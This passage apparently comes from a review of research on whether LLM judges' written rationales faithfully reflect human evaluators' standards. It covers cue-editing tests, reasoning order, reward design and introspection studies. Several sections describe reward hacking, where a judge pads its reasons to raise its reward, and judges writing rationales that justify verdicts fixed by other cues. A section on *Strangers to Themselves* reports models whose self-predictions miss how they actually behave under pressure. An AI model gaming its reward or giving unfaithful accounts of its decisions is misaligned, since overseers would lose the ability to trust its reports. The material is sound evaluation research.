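Cue tests look for influences that a rationale leaves out. Researchers can test whether the reasons it does give had any effect by editing the text being judged. In the example about coastal towns, the judge gave the pupil 4 out of 5 and said that the remark about the equator was wrong. If that remark lowered the score by a point, deleting it should raise the score to 5, while adding a few spelling mistakes elsewhere shouldn't change the score. If deleting the remark leaves the score at 4 but adding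 spelling mistakes lowers it to 3, the stated reason probably wasn't why the pupil lost the point.

The same edit can show that the teacher and the judge give a remark different weight even when their written reasons are similar. Deleting the remark might raise the teacher's score from 2 to 5 but the judge's only from 4 to 5.

Yupei Wang, Renfen Hu and Zhe Zhao applied this idea to essay scoring in 2024, using language models to help produce the edited essays. They found that older BERT-based scoring models responded mainly to sentence-level features, while large language models also responded to how an essay was organized, a difference that high agreement with human scores hadn't revealed.

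Editing an answer can confirm that a judge responds to something it should. In one test by Lukassen and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo damaged the reasoning in the better of two answers without changing that answer's conclusion. The typical model that returns only probabilities then lowered its probability for that answer by 0.83. These models can't explain their choices, but the edit shows that their verdicts depend on whether an answer's reasoning is sound.

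Editing only one thing is difficult, however. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered the accuracy of a typical model of this kind from 99% to 42%, but it may also have made that answer less clear, which would be a legitimate reason to prefer the other one. Deleting the remark about the equator makes the pupil's answer shorter as well as more accurate, so a careful test would include a second edit that removes a harmless sentence of the same length instead.

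### How a matching reason can hide what decided the verdict

Suppose date labels decide a judge's verdict on 30 of 100 pairs, and a teacher who never sees the labels has chosen the better answer in each pair. If the labels are random, the judge will agree with the teacher on about 15 of the 30. Its reasons will mention clarity and completeness, as GPT-4o's did, and the teacher may well have praised the same things. If so, a study that compared their rationales would count these 15 as matches in both verdict and reasons. Swapping the labels would make the judge choose the other answer in all 15 and find something to praise in it.

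If the newer answers are usually better, the judge could agree with the teacher on nearly all 30 pairs and give similar reasons each time. A judge that rewards length can likewise agree with a teacher who rewards accuracy.

Coverage can be high even when a cue has reversed the verdict. In the example with the 200 customer records, the judge listed almost the same evidence with and without the expert's note, including the number of records, the required fields and the spot checks. If a human reviewer had passed the agent and listed that evidence, the judge that failed the agent would still have covered nearly all the reviewer's reasons.

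The human's reasons may also leave out the cue, just as the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study did not mention position. Lukassen and colleagues cite earlier evidence that fake references and rich formatting influence human judges as well as models. A teacher and a model judge could both prefer an essay because of its impressive but invented references, and both write that it is "well supported". Their verdicts and reasons would match, and we would have to change the references to discover that they had influenced both.

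## What changes when judges must give reasons or are trained to match human ones

A judge's written reasons can affect its score only if it writes them first, since reasons written afterwards can only justify a score already given. This seems like a good argument for asking for reasons first.

Neither order guarantees faithful reasons, however. A judge that gives its reasons first may already be likely to give a low score once it has read the essay, and may write criticisms to fit that score. A judge that gives its score first may still explain it accurately. The newer judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested gave their reasons before their verdicts, and irrelevant cues still changed those verdicts.

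### Does asking for reasons improve the verdicts?

Mikhailov and colleagues tested their twelve judges with and without asking for a rationale before each verdict. Asking for rationales raised average macro-F1 by 1.4 points when the judges assessed all five criteria together, but lowered it by 1.5 points when they assessed them one at a time.

The 1.4-point gain comes entirely from the three weakest judges, which improved by 7.0 points on average. The other nine lost about half a point on average, and six of them got worse.

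Even the weak judges may not have reasoned much better when they had to write rationales. The share of their verdicts that were valid rose by 10.9 percentage points, and every invalid verdict counts as an error. If the extra valid verdicts were right as often as the others, they would explain about half of the improvement.

When judges took the criteria one at a time, rationales did the most harm on truthfulness (4.6 points), followed by safety (1.7) and relevance (1.3). Naturalness and overall quality barely changed. Annotators called most of the truthfulness and safety comparisons ties, and judges generally call fewer ties than people do. Perhaps a judge that has to write about truthfulness alone finds a small difference and picks a winner where the annotators saw a tie. Each judge answered each prompt only once, though, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

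### Reasons after the verdict

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, compared the two orders directly. Their judges, Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B, decided whether answers to medical and scientific questions met the items on a checklist. Each judge wrote a critique before the verdict, after it, or not at all. The researchers used the verdicts as rewards to train two small models, which a stronger model then graded on four test sets.

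Having the judge give its verdict before its critique produced the best trained model, or tied for the best, in 12 of the 16 combinations of judge, model and test set. In the published scores, models trained with the smaller judge averaged 1.8 points out of 100 higher when the verdict came first than when the critique did. With the larger judge, the difference was only 0.05 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write an inaccurate critique and then base its verdict on it.

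That would fit the results from *PRIMEAPE*, where writing reasons before the verdict lowered agreement when judges assessed one criterion at a time, as these judges also did. But the benefit of putting the verdict first may not extend to larger models. In a further test with a 7B judge training a 7B model, that order scored higher on three test sets by less than a point each and lower on the fourth by 3.5 points.

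Zhang and colleagues also had another model check whether each critique supported its verdict. Critiques written after the verdict supported it more often in seven of eight settings. We should expect this if the judge is writing to justify a verdict it can already see, so high consistency between critique and verdict can be a sign of rationalization.

Self-consistency also did not predict how useful a judge was for training. Scores from 0 to 10 were less consistent with their critiques than true-or-false verdicts, again in seven of eight settings. Yet training with the 0–10 scores produced the better model in 10 of 16 comparisons, probably because they can separate two answers that would both get "true".

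The study can't tell us which order agrees better with people, because its reference verdicts came from a majority vote of three models.

### Recording the evidence before choosing

Tapwal and colleagues propose a stricter procedure called Proof-Before-Preference, which has three steps:

1. The judge writes notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of each summary, quoting the passages that support each note. It doesn't give a verdict yet.
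2. The judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion. It can use only its notes, and it can't change them.
3. The total scores determine the ranking, and the judge justifies it by referring to the notes.

They compared this procedure with asking the judge for a direct verdict and with asking it to reason through the same four criteria without fixed notes. The table gives the range across their five small judges.

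| Result | Direct verdict | Reasoning by criteria | Proof-Before-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs called a tie when there were no labels | 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |
| Shift towards the first summary after adding correct labels (points) | 29 to 49 | 55 to 71 | −0.3 to 1 |
| Verdicts revised after correcting swapped labels | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
| Verdicts that moved towards a padded summary | 4–11% | 9–14% | 0–2% |
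| Explanations that echoed the padding | 30–55% | 48–70% | 15–26% |

Reasoning by criteria made the judges more sensitive to labels. This may be partly because these judges started with many ties, so more of their verdicts could move towards the first summary. It is also unclear how much of the reasoning came before the verdict, because the printed prompt for this version puts the verdict before the explanation.

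Proof-Before-Preference has by far the best numbers, but they are hard to interpret because it nearly always answers "tie". Most of its ties were probably right, since the two summaries were usually about equally good. But a judge that rarely picks a summary has few chances to show a bias towards either one. These tests don't show how well the procedure would resist a misleading label when one summary is clearly better.

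Labels could still influence the judges. With swapped labels, Zephyr chose a winner in only 103 of 1,000 pairs, but it revised 15% of its verdicts (about 150) when given the correct labels, so at least 47 must have changed from ties to choices.

One weakness is that the judge can see the labels while it writes its notes. It can't change the notes later, but it could choose quotations that flatter the summary with the better label from the start. Hiding the labels would be simpler where possible, but it wouldn't help with padding, which is part of the text.

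### Rewarding a judge for human reasons

Developers can also train a judge to give better reasons. The usual method rewards it only for the right verdict. A judge that guesses between two answers will be right half the time, so this method often rewards poor reasoning.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often this could happen by comparing judges' critiques with human ones. The critiques failed the comparison for 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. But models rarely reached the right answer to maths problems through invalid reasoning, because those problems have so many possible wrong answers.

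The method in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* rewards both the verdict and the reasons. The judge makes eight attempts at each comparison. Another model matches the reasons in each attempt to the human checklist, much as in MetaJudge, and the reward is:

reward = V × (1/H) × Σ P(k)·m(k)

- V is 1 if the verdict matches the human's, and 0 otherwise.
- H is the number of points on the human's checklist.
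- m(k) is 1 if the judge's k-th reason matches one of those points, and 0 otherwise.
- P(k) is the share of the judge's first k reasons that match.

The part after V is average precision, which gives more credit when the matching reasons are near the top of the list. Suppose a teacher makes two points, and the judge lists four reasons. If the first and third match, average precision is (1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83. If the third and fourth match, it is (1/3 + 2/4)/2 = 0.42. Training then makes the judge more likely to produce attempts like those that scored above the average of the eight.

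Rewarding the reasons alone didn't work, because the judge contradicted itself. The researchers mainly compared their method with rewarding the verdict alone. They trained two Qwen3 models with each method on HelpSteer3, changing only the reward, and tested them on two public benchmarks. RM-Bench tests whether a judge can detect subtle differences in content without being misled by style. JudgeBench has harder questions that require knowledge and reasoning.

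| Judge | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict only | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict and reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict only | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict and reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% |

Rewarding reasons helped both judges on both benchmarks, but the gains varied by subject. On JudgeBench, the larger judge improved from 76% to 95% on code but stayed at 82% on maths.

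The researchers then used each version of the larger judge to train another model, which they tested on Arena Hard v2, a benchmark of difficult prompts and creative writing. On creative writing, the model scored 41% before this training, 62% after training with the verdict-only judge, and 69% after training with the judge that had learned from reasons. On difficult prompts, it scored 19.1% with the verdict-only judge and 21.2% with the other, and the confidence intervals overlap. Arena Hard uses a model judge to score the answers, so these results don't directly show that people would prefer the higher-scoring ones.

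### Better judgment or more human-sounding reasons?

The benchmark results are good evidence that learning from human reasons can improve verdicts on new cases. During training, the two kinds of judge earned almost identical rewards for their verdicts. The difference appeared on new questions, and neither benchmark scores judges on how human-like their reasons are.

According to *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, a judge rewarded only for its verdict likely stops checking carefully because checking hardly affects the reward. Its reasons become vaguer, with more remarks like "Response B is more detailed" and fewer that point to a specific error. Such shortcuts may work on familiar comparisons but fail on harder ones.

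However, the improvement might not depend on the reasons being human. If all eight attempts reach the right verdict, a verdict-only reward scores them equally, and the judge learns nothing from comparing them. Rewarding reasons can give those attempts different scores, so the judge can still learn from them. Valid criticisms from another source might work just as well, and training a judge on them would show whether human reasons have any special value.

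Training a judge to match human reasons makes its similarity to humans harder to interpret. A measure often becomes less reliable once someone optimizes for it, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. This can happen here because the reward depends on what the judge wrote, not on whether those reasons produced its verdict.

When the judge was trained only on verdicts, the share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Rewarding it for matching human reasons cut that share to 0.05%, which the researchers see as a return to real comparison. But their human checklists contain only criticisms, so praise could never earn a reward, and a judge would learn to stop praising whether or not it had learned to compare.

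The reward also has a loophole. Adding reasons to the end of the list never lowers average precision, and any that happen to match will raise it. A judge could therefore gain by adding guesses, since training set no limit on the number of reasons. (The researchers did limit judges to a fixed number of reasons, such as five, when they measured Rationale Consistency.)

Wang and colleagues faced a similar choice when designing their reward. They tested several measures on 49 critiques that they had labelled as correct or incorrect. Recall, which measures coverage, was the most accurate, with 46 right. An F1 score based on the main points got 45 right with the same model doing the matching. They chose F1, partly because training on recall "tends to cause reward hacking", meaning that the model finds ways to raise its reward without doing the task better. Recall was a poor training target probably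 because a judge can increase it just by saying more.

A later method makes some kinds of gaming harder but moves further from human reasons. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, train a second model to write a checklist for each comparison, starting from 12,000 comparisons with human comments. A critique's score is:

F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Here m is the number of checklist points the critique gets right, u is the number it leaves out, and e is the number it gets wrong. A critique that gets two points right, leaves one out and gets one wrong scores 4/7, or 0.57. Getting a point wrong therefore lowers the score more than leaving it out.

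Li and colleagues report that EnGRICH outperforms both earlier methods on seven benchmarks. Some of its advantage over the method in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* may come from extra data. That method could use only the 12,000 comparisons with human comments, while EnGRICH also used 48,000 that had only verdicts. For those 48,000, the checklist writer earns rewards when its checklist ranks critiques with the right verdict above those with the wrong one. A checklist could do this well without containing the reasons a person would have given.

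Training can improve a judge's standards while making the similarity of its reasons weaker evidence of those standards. Suppose half of all judges apply a teacher's standards. Of these, 80% give reasons very similar to the teacher's, compared with 20% of the other judges. A judge that gives very similar reasons then has an 80% chance of applying the teacher's standards.

Suppose developers train every judge on the teacher's reasons. The share of judges that apply the teacher's standards rises from 50% to 70%, but very similar reasons now come from 95% of the judges that apply those standards and 75% of those that don't. A judge with very similar reasons therefore has only about a 75% chance of applying the teacher's standards (0.665 / 0.890). Judges have improved on average, but similar reasons are now much weaker evidence of which ones share the teacher's standards.

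Similarity to people whose comments were not used in training is better evidence. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* tests for this similarity using creative writing and a different group of annotators. The table shows each judge's Rationale Consistency.

| Judge | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 25.1% | 23.9% |
| Trained on verdicts only | 21.1% | 16.8% |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% |

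Training on reasons raised similarity by 12 points on data like its training data but by only 1.4 points on creative writing, so most of the increase didn't carry over to new people and a new kind of text. The clearer benefit on creative writing was avoiding the seven-point fall that came with verdict-only training.

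## When an explanation counts as evidence of alignment

A judge that applies a teacher's standards will often give the teacher's reasons, but so will many judges that don't. A match is therefore evidence of alignment only to the extent that it is likelier from a judge that shares the standards. Bayes' rule shows how far it should change our minds:

odds after the match = odds before it × P(match if standards are shared) / P(match if they aren't)

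The ratio of the two probabilities is called the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, the match tells us nothing.

### What one match is worth

Suppose there is a 70% chance that a judge shares a teacher's standards. Judges that share them give a reason highly similar to the teacher's for 60% of essays, and judges that don't still do so for 45%, because they are describing the same essay and using the same rubric. If 1,000 judges each comment on one essay, 420 of the 700 that share the standards give a highly similar reason, and so do 135 of the other 300. A judge that gives a highly similar reason then has a 420/555 chance of sharing the standards, or about 76%, which is only about six points above our original estimate.

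A more specific match can be much stronger evidence that a judge shares the teacher's standards. Suppose the essay gets one temperature wrong in its fourth paragraph, and the teacher takes off two points for it. Perhaps 30% of judges that share the standards would take off two points and cite that error, compared with 3% of the others. If 700 of 1,000 judges share the standards, 210 of them would do this, along with 9 of the other 300. A judge that does this would then have a 96% chance of sharing the standards.

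| Invented evidence | If standards are shared | If they aren't | Likelihood ratio | Estimate (from 70%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generally similar reason | 60% | 45% | 1.33 | 76% |
| No generally similar reason | 40% | 55% | 0.73 | 63% |
| Same error, same deduction | 30% | 3% | 10 | 96% |
| Not the same error and deduction | 70% | 97% | 0.72 | 63% |
| Generally similar reason, after reading the teacher's | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 71% |

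A specific match between a model judge's reasons and a human evaluator's is strong evidence that they share standards, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that they don't, because most judges that share the human's standards wouldn't produce such a match either.

Weak matches over many essays are rarely independent evidence, because a judge that happens to write like the teacher will match on essay after essay for that one reason. Ten generally similar reasons would raise the estimate from 70% to 98% if each were independent, so adding them up usually overstates the evidence.

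Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) give real figures for a related calculation in *JudgeProfile*. They had 21 model judges choose the better response in each of 50,013 pairs and say which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity or correctness. They left out two judges that were strongly affected by the order of the responses. When two of the other 19 judges preferred the same response, they agreed on 91.9% of the attribute comparisons, compared with 85.9% when they preferred different responses.

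The likelihood ratio for agreeing about an attribute is therefore only 0.919/0.859, or 1.07. If we start with a 70% chance that two judges prefer the same response, learning that they agree about a typical attribute raises that chance to 71%, while learning that they disagree lowers it to 57%. Disagreement is therefore more informative here than agreement.

Agreement about some attributes can be stronger evidence than agreement about others. Judges that preferred different responses still agreed about harmfulness 91.5% of the time, but about factual accuracy only 64.2%. The likelihood ratio for agreement therefore can't exceed 1.09 (1/0.915) for harmfulness, while it could be as high as 1.56 for factual accuracy.

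These figures predict whether two judges will reach the same verdict, not whether they share standards. They also compare models with one another, but Cao and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small human study. On 21 contested cases, seven people agreed on 92.8% of attribute comparisons but only 57.6% of overall choices.

### What does similarity add to past agreement?

Anyone who can compare a model judge's reasons with a teacher's usually has the teacher's scores too, and can simply check how often the judge's scores match them. Measuring the similarity of their reasons is therefore useful only if, among judges with the same past agreement, it helps predict which will agree more with the teacher on new essays.

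A simple experiment could test whether the similarity of a model judge's reasons to a human's helps predict their later agreement. A teacher and a large group of model judges score and comment on the same 200 essays. For the first 100, the researcher records how often each judge agrees with the teacher and how similar their reasons are. The researcher then checks whether those two measures together predict agreement on the other 100 essays better than past agreement alone. No published study of model judges seems to have done this. The training experiment in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* comes closest, but it shows the value of training a judge on human reasons, not of measuring how similar its reasons are to a human's.

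Similarity between the judge's and teacher's reasons is most likely to help when there are few scores. If a judge matches 16 of a teacher's 20 scores, the 95% interval for its true rate of agreement is about 58% to 92%. Comparing its reasons with the teacher's comments on those essays might narrow that interval, but the teacher could use the time it takes to write comments to score more essays, which would also narrow it. With 64 matches out of 80, the interval is 70% to 87%. A fair test would compare 20 essays with scores and comments against however many essays the teacher could have scored in the same time.

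Reasons could also help where past agreement is misleading. Using only the surface form of the texts, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a popular set of chatbot comparisons. A judge can therefore match the labels in such data fairly often without applying the standards that the data are supposed to test. A judge that also names the specific errors that people named is less likely to have done so.

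Similarity between written reasons is useful when the human evaluator leaves comments but no scores, as when a teacher gives feedback on first drafts. Without scores, we can't measure past agreement, so even weak evidence of alignment helps.

### Which matches deserve more weight?

Five conditions make a matching reason better evidence, because each makes the match less likely from a judge with different standards.

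| Condition | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| The reason names a fact that someone can check | The remark would suit almost any essay |
| Changing that fact changes the verdict | Something else decided the score |
| The explanation helps a reader predict new verdicts | The reason fits this essay but doesn't describe how the judge scores |
| The judge hasn't seen the human's reasons | The judge copied them |
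| The human hasn't seen the judge's reasons | The human adopted them |

The last two conditions are easy to arrange. A judge's prompt or training data can contain a human's reasons. A teacher who reads the judge's comment before writing their own may start looking for the same faults. In both cases the likelihood ratio falls towards 1, as in the last row of the earlier table.

Showing the judge the teacher's comments on *other* essays is less of a problem if the aim is to learn that teacher's standards, because the judge still has to work out which standards apply to the new essay.

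### Does the verdict change when the facts do?

Tests with irrelevant cues check whether a verdict stays the same when it should, and Chen and colleagues also checked whether it changes when it should. They asked seven judges whether scientific claims went further than the evidence. Some of the edits to these claims changed only wording or format. Others changed what a claim asserted, and human annotators decided which of those edits altered the correct verdict.

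The researchers set each judge's cut-off so that its verdict stayed the same after at least 90% of the harmless edits. On average, the verdicts then stayed the same after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed after only 31.9% of the important ones. We need both numbers because a judge that always gives the same verdict would get a perfect score on the harmless edits, and one that changes its verdict after any edit would get a perfect score on the important ones.

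The judges changed their verdicts nearly six times as often after an important edit as after a harmless one (31.9% against 5.5%), so a changed verdict is good evidence that the edited fact matters to the judge. But they missed about two thirds of the important edits. Their verdicts changed more often when an edit made a claim cover more situations (from "this basin" to "all basins") than when it made a claim more confident (from "may improve" to "substantially and consistently improves"). A judge and a scientist could therefore both write "overstates the evidence", even though the judge would miss many overconfident claims that the scientist would reject.

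A stated reason may be genuine even if the verdict stays the same after that reason is removed. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives an example based on US public housing rules. A family has too many assets and also owns a suitable home, and either fact is enough to disqualify it. A language model correctly explains that the assets are over the limit. The family reduces its assets, reapplies, and is refused because of the home.

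Arunkumar calls an explanation "recourse-valid" if changing the facts it cites could reverse the decision. The study covers 20 language models and seven sets of rules, including those for food assistance, student aid and access to software. A program applied the rules, and the models only explained its decisions. In six of the seven sets, when a denial had two or more separate reasons, an explanation that named only one was not recourse-valid in at least 95% of cases.

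Checking that a reason is true doesn't solve this problem. The study scores each check by how often it ranks a recourse-valid explanation above one that isn't, so guessing scores 0.5. Checking whether the explanation named a true reason scored 0.93 for denials with a single reason, among the smaller open models, but 0.49 for denials with several reasons, among all 20 models. A judge, GPT-6 Luna, scored 0.62 when asked whether the stated reasons were true and 0.97 when asked whether acting on them would work. A weaker judge, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 0.67 on the second question.

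A recourse-valid explanation can still lead to bad advice, because it may name the right fact without giving the right change. For three small models, 25% to 34% of explanations were recourse-valid, but when the models told people exactly what to change, following the advice reversed only 17% to 21% of the denials. The strongest models gave recourse-valid explanations 92% to 99% of the time, but their average fell to 84% when four or more separate reasons applied.

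A model judge and a human evaluator can give the same verdict and the same written reason while applying different standards. Suppose a teacher fails any answer on coastal towns that makes a false claim or leaves out stored heat, while a model judge fails only those that make a false claim. A pupil's answer makes a false claim about the equator and leaves out stored heat. The teacher and the judge both fail it, and both write "The equator claim is false." When the pupil corrects the claim, the judge passes the answer, but the teacher still fails it because it leaves out stored heat.

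A careful tester would therefore ask the judge for every reason that applies, then correct the faults in the answer, both one at a time and all together. Numerical scores make this easier, because a score can rise with each correction even if the answer still fails.

### Can a reader predict the judge's next verdict?

If an explanation reveals how a judge decides, it should help someone predict what the judge will do next. Researchers call this simulatability. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested it as follows:

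1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. Another model, the predictor, sees the question and answer but not the explanation. It predicts the first model's answer for a similar patient.
3. The predictor tries again, this time with the explanation.
4. The researchers compare both predictions with the first model's actual answer.

They report the improvement as a share of the most that was possible:

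gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 75% to 80%, the gain is 0.05/0.25, or 20%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations were useful on average. The gain also varied by subject, from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes.

However, explanations misled all five predictors in 6% to 15% of cases for the ten models with published figures. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing the principle of avoiding active measures when the numbers are equal, but it swerved when the men and women changed places.

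Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. Across the five model families tested, the gain was 30% to 36% with the original explanations and 28% to 33% with the replacements, a drop of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Around nine tenths of the benefit therefore came from information that another model could supply. The remainder is small but consistent, which suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that outsiders lack.

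This kind of test could compare a judge with a teacher directly. A reader would predict the judge's scores for new essays three times: without any comments, with the judge's comments on earlier essays, and with the teacher's. If the teacher's comments help as much as the judge's own, the two probably have similar standards. Repeating the test with a second teacher's comments would show whether the benefit is specific to the first teacher.

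Such a test works only if the reader uses the comments, which a language model may not do. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), language models predicted the outputs of text classifiers, such as the profession a classifier would assign to a biography. The researchers balanced the test so that the classifier was wrong half the time, which meant that always giving the true answer would score 50%. On several datasets, the language models scored above 70% without seeing any explanation or example of the classifier's behaviour, partly because they often made the same mistakes as the classifier.

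Explanations usually improved these scores only slightly, and their content didn't always matter. When the choice was between dentist, physician and surgeon, one method linked "dentist" to words like "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another linked it to "Scholarship" and "Professor", yet both led to the same average score of 71.2%. Poché and colleagues suspect that the predictors mostly made their own classifications of the texts, which was easier than working out what the classifier would do. Telling them explicitly to imitate the classifier generally made the scores worse.

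Hiding the category names created another problem. With "surgeon" renamed "Class 0", the best-scoring explanation only identified Class 0 as surgeon, without describing how the classifier assigns categories.

Mayne and colleagues avoid part of this problem by subtracting the accuracy without explanations, because a predictor that ignores them gains nothing. For essays, it would also help to focus on cases where the judge's score is surprising. If a judge gives an excellent essay a 2, a reader who simply grades the essay will get it wrong, and only a good explanation of the judge's standards will help. (The predictors Poché and colleagues used were fairly small and didn't reason before answering, so stronger ones might make better use of explanations.)

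### When the real influences don't look like reasons

Another way to avoid relying on a model's own account is to find the parts of a text that affect its output. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), Namazov, Koref and Habernal did this for a classifier that predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. They used two methods, MaRC and ISR, to extract short passages from each case. The classifier should make the same prediction from good passages alone, and removing them should weaken that prediction.

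MaRC's passages scored 0.61 for preserving the prediction, compared with 0.25 for random passages, and 0.78 for weakening it when removed, compared with 0.45. ISR's passages scored clearly higher than random ones on removal (0.62) but barely higher on preservation (0.28).

A legal expert then read the passages from ten cases without any other context. In seven cases for MaRC and nine for ISR, the expert found that the passages neither supported a finding of violation nor were sufficient to reach one. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based". The passages that another expert had marked in the same cases were whole paragraphs or long, coherent extracts.

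The passages extracted to explain the classifier's predictions scored well for faithfulness, but a lawyer found them implausible. The classifier predicted outcomes reasonably well (F1 of 0.77), but that didn't mean it relied on anything a lawyer would recognize as a reason. Some of the mismatch may come from the extraction methods, which cut sentences off in the middle. The study also relied on one expert's assessment of ten cases.

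Model judges were poor substitutes for that expert. The best of three, Llama 3.1 70B, had a kappa of 0.40 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.71) with the expert on whether the passages were sufficient.

### Can models report their own standards?

The best evidence that a model can accurately describe its own standards comes from Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo, and gave each one random weights from −100 to 100 on five attributes. They then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker, without ever stating the weights in the training data.

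The models learned to choose accordingly. Weights estimated from their new choices correlated at 0.84 and 0.87 with the intended ones. When the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute, the answers correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights the models actually used.

Common sense can't explain this result, since Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. Before this training, the models' answers had almost no correlation with the weights (0.10 and −0.01). The trained models also couldn't infer the weights from their earlier choices, because each question came in a separate conversation.

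Training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for decision-makers that the examples didn't include. It also raised them from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70 for preferences that the researchers hadn't instilled. The correlations after training are close to the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found in one of their studies of people choosing homes.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, call this "the most carefully controlled positive result in this literature". But they and Plunkett and colleagues note that learning to choose like Macbeth might also have taught the model a fact about Macbeth's preferences, which it later recalls without observing how it decides. If accurate, a recalled fact is just as useful for learning a judge's general standards. It is less useful for finding out why a particular essay got a 2, because something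 else may have influenced that score.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with open models from the Qwen3 family. Models of every size learned to make the right choices, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, came to report the trained weights accurately. Its reports improved much later than its choices did:

| Stage of training | Choices and intended weights | Reports and weights actually used |
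|---|---|---|
| Earlier (step 1,000) | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Later (step 3,000) | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At the earlier stage, this model mostly applied the intended standards but couldn't describe them. A judge trained on a teacher's scores might similarly apply the teacher's standards but give quite different reasons, so a poor match between their reasons is not strong evidence that their standards differ. Two smaller models tended to report the opposite of how they chose, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

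Atkinson and colleagues also examined whether the models relied on the same trained components to choose and to report. On a scale where 1 means identical patterns of importance, the average overlap was 0.34 for models with accurate reports and 0.08 for models with inaccurate ones. This suggests that the accurate reports came at least partly from what drove the choices. However, the two groups' scores overlapped too much for the measure to show whether this was true of any single model.

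Models seem much worse at describing behaviour that nobody has specifically trained into them. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models how often they would do things like abandon a correct answer under pressure, then compared the models' predictions with their measured behaviour.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
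| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same model, asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 |

The last two rows also use the exact questions. A model's answers about itself were therefore no better than its answers about AI in general. The models also predicted less harmful behaviour from themselves than from a generic AI agent. The first result resembles Nisbett and Wilson's finding that people's explanations of their own judgments were close to outsiders' guesses. A judge's statement that it puts accuracy first may only describe what graders are generally supposed to do.

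We can test whether a judge shares a teacher's standards by estimating both sets of weights from scores, as lens model researchers do, instead of relying on self-reports. Cao and colleagues show that this works for model judges. The weights they estimated from each judge's choices were highly reproducible across halves of the data (0.91 to 0.99) but differed between judges, with an average correlation of 0.61.

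They also kept each judge's attribute comparisons but learned new weights for the attributes from reference verdicts, some of them human. On held-out pairs, average agreement with the reference rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. In three datasets they examined more closely, most of the benefit came from the first 128 to 256 verdicts. A teacher who has already scored a few hundred essays may therefore be able to correct a judge's weights without writing any comments.
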